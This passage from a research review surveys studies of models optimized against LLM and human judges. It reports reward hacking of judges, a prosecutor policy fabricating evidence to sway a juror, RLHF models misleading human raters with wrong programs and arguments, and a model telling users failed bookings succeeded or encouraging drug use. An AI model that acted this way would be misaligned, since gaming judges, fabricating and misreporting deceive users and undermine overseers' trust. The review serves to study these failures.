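| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed. It used marking criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, which improved its test score but did not stop the hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges scored less than a point apart but led to opposite results.

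The test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Ordinary models had written them, not a policy trained for hundreds of steps to maximize the judge's reward. The test therefore measured how well a judge ranks normal answers, but the outcome of training depended on answers of a kind that hardly existed when the researchers ran the test.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered, and so did the amount of reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring was hacked sooner and more severely than one that wrote about 200. Training with a judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens led to the highest scores from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical to making the judge useful in training.

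A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn to make the same mistakes, so any trick that fools one will fool the other. Policies trained against the other judges found tricks that didn't fool the gold judge, so its scores fell and exposed the problem, but policies trained against the imitators found a trick that did fool it. On this reading, the reasoning judges' failures were harder to detect, but the judges were no more reliable. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because it has no human ratings of the answers, but a policy that refuses to write a harmless essay is plainly not giving better answers.

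In gold-judge experiments generally, a falling gold score means something has gone wrong, but a rising score may mean either that the policy has improved or that it has learned to fool both judges. Checking the results with a second strong judge may not help much, since GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, was fooled by the same policy. Similarly, in Lukassen and colleagues' bias tests, the decision models and the 2026 LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest panels of judges and retraining the judge on adversarial answers as possible remedies.

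### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

If test scores don't identify a judge that will fail, a developer needs some other check before training. Lyu and colleagues propose one based on how reinforcement learning finds a flaw. Training can only reinforce a behaviour if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the flaw's *exposure*:

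exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of its answers that show the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on those flawed answers. The result is how many times per step the policy can expect a reward for the flaw when training begins.

For example, with 256 answers per step, as in their experiments, three invented flaws might compare as follows.

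| Flaw | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 15% | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |

C is the greatest danger when measured by exposure, but an audit of the judge alone would identify B, and a survey of the policy's habits would identify A.

To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. On its own, the model produced the 14 kinds of non-answer only 19 times in about 175,000 responses. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded them far too rarely for the model to learn any of them in 300 training steps.

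The researchers therefore planted the flaws before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with non-answers. Each kind of non-answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that a flaw's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then measured p from 4,000 samples of the fine-tuned model and each judge's acceptance rate on 471 problems, and recorded their predictions before reinforcement learning began.

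They ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited when there was a lasting rise of at least 5 percentage points in the share of the policy's answers that showed the flaw, were wrong and won the judge's approval. This happened in 12 runs. The first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, the one with the highest false positive rate from the judge in 6, and the one most frequent in the policy's own answers in 2. In five of the runs, the first flaw was like C in the table, with the highest product of the two measures but not the highest value of either.

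Exposure also roughly predicted when a flaw would take hold. The policy was usually rewarded for a flaw a few hundred times before the flaw took hold, so a flaw with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time.

The planted share was large, which may have made the result easy to get. The researchers partly addressed this with six further runs, each with only two planted flaws that together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure was right in all six runs.

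All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard set of problems, of which the original model solved about 17%, rather than the easy set, of which it solved about 76%. The judges accepted non-answers about equally often in both sets, so the difference came from the size of the advantage each accepted non-answer received. If a non-answer is the only response in its group of eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of only about 0.5. Honest attempts at hard problems mostly fail, so an accepted non-answer has fewer other accepted responses in its group and gets a larger advantage. The two sets also mixed problem sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

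This is a problem because the main purpose of training with judges is to improve models on tasks they can't yet do well. Training reinforces a trick that the judge accepts most strongly on those tasks.

Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of exploitation. The judge that was about 98% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was only 93% accurate, was exploited in one. Across the core runs, ranking judges by accuracy was worse than guessing for predicting which flaws a policy would exploit. The false positive rate was a much better predictor, and exposure was only slightly better than that. A developer who can't sample the policy would therefore still learn a good deal by testing the judge on non-answers. The main advantage of exposure was in predicting which flaw the policy would exploit first.

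Fixing the most obvious flaw didn't help much. In four repeat runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a simple rule. When they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, the same flaw still came first. When they blocked the one that had come first in the original run, the policy found another only 10 to 20 steps later than in that run. Exposure predicted the new one in three of the four runs. It was less useful for predicting what happened later in training, when a flaw that the judge accepted more often sometimes displaced the first one. By then the policy was using the first flaw in most of its answers, so only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate could stand out.

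The method can only check for flaws that someone has already thought of. The invented-rule trick in Liu and colleagues' experiment would not have been on a list of non-answers, and its effect on the gold judge's scores became obvious only after 700 steps or more. A sample of the policy's answers, like best-of-n, can also miss a rare behaviour that long training would find. The study tested only one policy, which was small and had learned its flaws from the researchers. In the control runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will pick up first, but much weaker evidence about how often such flaws arise without being planted.

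### When the reward is a change in belief

In the experiments so far, the judge graded a piece of work. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a policy for changing a judge's mind. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The policy played the prosecutor and had a list of the evidence. After each of three speeches, an LLM juror, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gave its probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

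The prosecutor always argued for guilt, so the setup was a form of consultancy with an assigned answer. The researchers measured whether the prosecutor's claims appeared in the evidence, not whether the juror reached the right verdict.

The main results come from a "stubborn" juror that was instructed to require overwhelming proof and started at a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter policy raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points out of a possible 90, which left the juror about 96% sure of guilt. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the increase was 37 points before training and 86 after.

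Over the same 100 steps, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained policy cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and no pub had video surveillance at the time. The policy also misstated the real evidence and told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. By the end of training, about 73% of games against a neutral juror that began at 50% contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The stubborn juror was more sceptical but still believed the fabrications.

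The researchers told the policy to be honest, so they didn't ask for the fabrications. But they also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, and the juror couldn't see the evidence list to check. A juror who could consult the record would presumably have been harder to fool. Still, people and models often have to judge claims they can't check, and after training on trials alone, the policies also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

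### What the reward favoured

To find out why training favoured fabrication, Wei and colleagues examined which persuasion methods were associated with high reward. They used a list of 42 methods, classing 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. They collected 8,800 transcripts, some from policies instructed to use a particular method, and had a model mark which methods appeared in each.

To measure how each method relates to the juror's final belief, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model, then calculated the correlation between what was left. Without this adjustment, the comparison would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence than others and some prompts produce better speeches whatever the method. A positive correlation means that the juror was more convinced than usual for that case and prompt when the method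 appeared.

Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information had some of the highest correlations with reward. Several acceptable methods, such as logical argument, also had positive correlations, so training didn't need to make the policy dishonest to raise the reward. But it reinforced whatever worked, and fabrication was easy to find and worked well. The methods often appear in the same speech, so the correlations can't show exactly how much each one contributes. Still, the misaligned methods with the highest correlations were also the ones whose use grew most in training, which seems to support the view that training reinforced them because they worked.

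### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues tried to determine whether policies that invent evidence know that it doesn't exist or have lost track of what was on the evidence list. They took 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asked the model at each of those steps whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw the case and the evidence with no role to play. In the other, it was put back in the middle of the trial as prosecutor, and the judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully.

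Fabrications became easier to recognize as false as training went on, which suggests they became more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications. All the models made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not.

The researchers conclude that the fabrications are partly deception and partly hallucination, where the model doesn't notice that it has made something up. The result for the prosecutor's role is harder to interpret than they suggest. They attribute the extra mistakes to hallucination under pressure, but the test can't rule out that a policy trained to win trials tells the judge its evidence is real because this helps it win, even if it would say otherwise outside the courtroom. The decline in the neutral setting is better evidence of a real loss of ability, because a false answer there wouldn't help the model win.

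### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy was to give the policy definitions of all 42 methods and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned methods used per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Adding fine-tuning on 614 honest transcripts produced larger reductions, of up to 45%. Most of the benefit disappeared once training rewarded the policy for the juror's belief. The policy sometimes identified methods as forbidden in its private reasoning and then used them in its speech.

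Teaching the policies to recognize fabrications, which the researchers added as a second training objective, also failed. The policies became nearly perfect at spotting fabricated claims but used about as many misaligned methods as before. Some of the fabrication may have come from failing to notice it, but improving detection made little difference while the reward still favoured fabrication.

Changing the reward did reduce the models' use of misaligned methods. An auditing model read each transcript, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned method it found. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned methods per game had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Combining the penalty with honest demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, increased the reductions to 72% and 60%. Threats, pressure and other forms of coercion fell more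 than false or distorted claims did.

Training the policies to be honest limited how much more persuasive they became. With the penalty alone, their effect on the juror's belief grew by only about 26% over training. Adding the demonstrations raised this to 31% for the smaller model and 48% for the larger. The stronger model's demonstrations seem to have shown the policies acceptable ways to persuade that they wouldn't have found by themselves.

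The auditor and the juror were the same model, but the auditor had the evidence list and specific instructions to compare the speech with it, so it caught many claims that the juror believed. This suggests that what a judge can check may matter more than how capable it is. But the penalty also makes the auditor part of the reward, so a policy could learn to get past it, and the measured improvement could then overstate the real one. Human reviewers checked the auditor's findings on 30 transcripts, some of them from policies halfway through training with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of its decisions. That is reassuring for short runs, but it doesn't show that the auditor would stay reliable for as long as the 1,200 steps in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

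### Simulated customers and voters

An earlier study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), found a similar but weaker effect with a milder form of training. Two 8-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one most of the audience preferred.

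GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as misleading product claims and disinformation. These increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. Some of the percentage increases look large because the starting rates were so low. The largest, 189%, was in the other model's disinformation, which rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The gains in persuasiveness were also small, with the trained models winning at most 58% of comparisons with their untrained versions.

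In a check that the other studies lack, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from a model trained on the simulated customers' choices and one from the same model before training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

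## What happens when models are optimized to convince people?

El and Zou's check shows which product descriptions people preferred, but not whether the descriptions misled anyone. To measure that, people need to judge a model's responses from before and after training, on questions with known answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the first direct measurement of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the policy's reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's ratings.

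### Training on human approval

In the first of two tasks, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' study. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

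The second task was to write programs for algorithmic problems. A program was correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based a reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). For the full set of tests, the correlation with people's verdicts was only 0.49.

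The judges were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
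|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first case, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

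If we assume the share of correct answers didn't change, we can work out which answers received the extra approvals, because accepting wrong answers raises the judges' error rate and accepting right ones lowers it. In programming, approval and error both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the net increase in approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for about 8 of the 9 extra points of approval. With the task-specific reward model, judges accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer right ones.

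Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible judges can't explain these results. The judges didn't put in less effort either. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

Even before training, the policy invented evidence, but this was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it supplied authoritative-looking statistics and chose quotations that seemed to support its answer. Its arguments also became more consistent. The untrained policy might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which revealed the error.

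Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the judge's tests while failing most of the full set. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward, then had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on how well the policy argued, and judges often answered that they were unsure. A developer who compared the policies by human approval would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

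The researchers also had difficulty detecting the problem by checking the models' internal activations for signs of deception. This method was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than chance on the models in this study.

### Could the policy have learned to be right?

One objection is that the judges were too rushed. They had three minutes, and most people need about 15 to read a 5,000-token passage, so much of the time they could only skim the passage and trust the argument. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the judges' ability. But they point out that developers often collect ratings from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each, so three minutes is not unusually short.

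*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) raises a more serious objection to the reading task. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens before the policy received them in training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. So the policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward models could not recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

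They then fixed these problems for the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full passages, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut the policy's passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

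Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so they say that even this last run showed none. That definition is too narrow here. It excludes a policy that stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing, even though such a policy would fit Wen and colleagues' main finding. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so they can't rule out that a policy that is right 72% of the time became better at defending the 28% of answers it gets wrong.

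Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but a much weaker defence of withholding most of it from the policy, because a developer who wanted right answers would at least let the policy read the whole passage.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the policy could read most problems in full, and the flaw in its reward matched a real habit of human judges. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found accounted for most of the effect.

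The reading experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when a policy can improve its score only by being more convincing. A policy can also be in this situation without a bug if the problems are too hard for it, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The policies in both of Wen and colleagues' tasks had only about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger policy could often have won approval more easily by solving the problem.

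### Training on users' feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products because developers optimized for feedback from users instead of paid raters. Carroll had earlier studied user feedback with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

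In one scenario, the model tried to book a flight or other ticket for the user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

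The researchers then made only some users susceptible and gave the model background about each one. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else. An average over all users would barely change.

Two precautions were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour a little, but raised the policy's scores on standard safety tests by more than its behaviour justified. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but in others the policy learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment shows what a policy can learn from susceptible users, but because its users were simulated, it can't show how many real users are susceptible.

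### Larger models and single messages

In these studies, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval. Other researchers have directly measured how far models can shift people's opinions, usually on political questions. Their experiments can't measure judge accuracy because these questions have no agreed answer, but the best ones also check whether the model's factual claims are true.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 American adults for their views on one of ten policy issues. Before answering, some read a message of 150 to 250 words from one of 24 language models, others read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers assumed that the largest, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at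 least 300 billion. The researchers gave the open models the same basic training in following instructions so that the comparison would mainly reflect size.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about 2.9 points. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest ones, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. A curve that flattens faster than this logarithmic trend fitted the data slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain about 1.25.

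Small models may have been less persuasive largely because they sometimes failed to write a proper argument. The researchers scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, and this score was the only feature they examined that significantly predicted persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores, which may explain why persuasiveness leveled off.

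None of the 24 models was trained specifically to persuade. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, cautions that models optimized to persuade might exceed the apparent ceiling of about 12 points.

### Optimizing a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

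A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by about 3 points more. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model moved opinion about 1.6 points further. The gain was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but size had no reliable effect among models that companies had finished with their own methods. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1). It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were presumably the same size.

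The researchers also optimized models for persuasion. In one method, they fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This had no significant effect on how persuasive the models were.

The other method was best-of-n with a stand-in for the human listener:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a person's opinion would move.
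2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Selecting replies this way raised the Llama models' effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The study's preprint reports that the smaller model went from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with little computing power could therefore match the persuasiveness of a leading model of the time. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

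The method chose among 12 candidates at every turn, so the optimization accumulated. By the formula for best-of-n, one choice among 12 gives a KL divergence of at most 1.6 from the original model. Over seven turns this adds up to at most about 11, slightly more than a single choice among 60,000. But the method only chose among replies that the model already produced under a given prompt. The researchers expect that choosing among replies to different prompts would have worked better.

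A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about the two methods. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it further to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03.

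This result may not deserve much weight. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts, so part of the gain may come from undoing that training. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. The preference training used a fixed set of old arguments, while Hackenburg and colleagues' method selected among new replies for each listener.

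### Prompts, personal details and the number of claims

Changing the prompt had about as much effect as the reward model. The researchers compared a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts that recommended specific strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two techniques from political psychology, one of which recasts the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

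Personalization mattered much less. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.4 to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than 1 point.

The more persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, which the researchers counted using GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the factual prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

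However, the number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's gain. Selecting replies with the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The reward model probably also favored replies for which claims they made or how they presented them.

### More persuasive and less accurate

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also lowered this share.

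| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for persuasion (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Factual prompt | +2.3 points, average of all models | −10 to −16 points for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |

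The first row gives the cleanest evidence about optimization, because the only change was that the model's replies were chosen for persuasiveness. Accuracy fell slightly. It fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but we don't know what OpenAI changed or whether any of it was meant to make the model more persuasive. The second row shows that training on successful persuasion doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

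When Wei and colleagues trained models' weights against an LLM juror, fabrications more than quadrupled, a much sharper change than Hackenburg and colleagues saw. This may be partly because Hackenburg and colleagues only selected among existing replies, but the two studies also differed in their listeners and subject matter.

The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, prompts and methods. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

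In these results, more persuasion often came with less accuracy, but this doesn't show that the false claims caused the extra persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of facts it can state accurately, in which case the errors would be a by-product of making so many claims.

The researchers found some support for this explanation. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, and it became slightly less persuasive, though the difference was not statistically significant. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this second test is weak evidence about the effect of a large increase. A better test would have models argue for true and false claims under the same conditions.

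If false claims are a by-product of optimization, then checking facts and removing errors should make models only slightly less persuasive, and developers would have less reason to resist doing so. If people are persuaded by the false claims themselves, optimization will keep pushing models to make them.

These numbers also have limited relevance outside an experiment because the participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense political conversations with a chatbot.

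### More recent models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. They measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side on two issues: a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

In the first experiment in August 2025, models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a campaign advertisement from an earlier study. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since participants watched a video for 30 to 60 seconds but had a conversation of about seven turns with a model.

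In the second experiment, run that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 19 points, followed by GPT-5 at 16, Gemini 3 at 15 and Grok 4 at 12. The margins of error were wide, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The study also casts doubt on whether information generally makes models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg and colleagues' factual prompt and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Conversations with more sources and figures were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition or calling a representative. This may be partly because a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already being persuaded.

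If newer models can persuade without making many claims, they might also avoid the errors that came with those claims, or they might rely on methods that a fact-checker can't assess. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the accuracy of what the models said, so we can't tell which from their results.

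## When two sides are assigned, does optimizing both help the judge find the truth?

The political experiments couldn't compare how persuasive true and false positions are, because the questions had no agreed answers. A debate with assigned sides makes the comparison possible, because an experimenter can optimize both debaters in the same way and see whose persuasiveness increases more.

Khan and colleagues ran the experiment that most later studies build on or dispute. They found that optimizing both debaters to be persuasive helped the one arguing for the true answer more, so the judge's accuracy rose. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer, the judge's accuracy fell as the model became more persuasive.

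### Debating a story the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. They chose science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens and kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters therefore knew more than the judge even when the same model played every role.

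Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quote as verified if it matched the text. The judge was told to trust only verified quotes. Debate and consultancy transcripts could each contain at most 900 words, because LLM judges tended to favor longer arguments.

The researchers used two methods to make debaters more persuasive, best-of-n and critique-and-refinement. The scoring model used in best-of-n, like the judge, had not read the story. In critique-and-refinement, a model wrote several critiques of a draft argument, the scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the draft. Best-of-n worked better for the same number of model calls.

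### Measuring the honest advantage

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 of them, built from four language models with different amounts of optimization. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A player rated 100 points above its opponent should therefore win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. The researchers chose the ratings that best predicted the actual win rates.

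They then treated each debater as two players, with a true-side rating for defending correct answers and a false-side rating for defending wrong ones. The honest advantage is the true-side rating minus the false-side rating. If a debater's ratings are 150 and −50, its honest advantage is 200 points. When it debates a copy of itself, the true side should therefore win 76% of the time, which is also the judge's accuracy. If optimization raised both ratings by 100 points, the debater would become more persuasive but the judge would be no more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the true-side rating rises more than the false-side rating.

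In the tournament, models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, and the judge's accuracy again rose with the debater's rating. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

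For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16. In the final test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | About 89% | About 93% |

The accuracy figure for humans who read the whole story comes from an earlier study with a less strictly filtered set of questions, so the real ceiling is probably higher. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

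Most of the human judges' errors in debates came from weak arguments for the right answer. The researchers read every debate that a judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Often the debater left out a quote from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, the honest debater failed to respond adequately to its opponent. This suggests that better debaters could have raised accuracy further.

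### How much of the gain came from optimization

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament differed both in how much optimization they received and in which language model they used. The choice of model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy could therefore mainly reflect that more capable models make better debaters, in which case it would be little evidence about the effect of optimizing any one of them.

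The researchers partly addressed this by plotting only GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters at different values of n, and judge accuracy still rose with win rate. But a later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael), describes the trend as ambiguous for GPT-4-level models.

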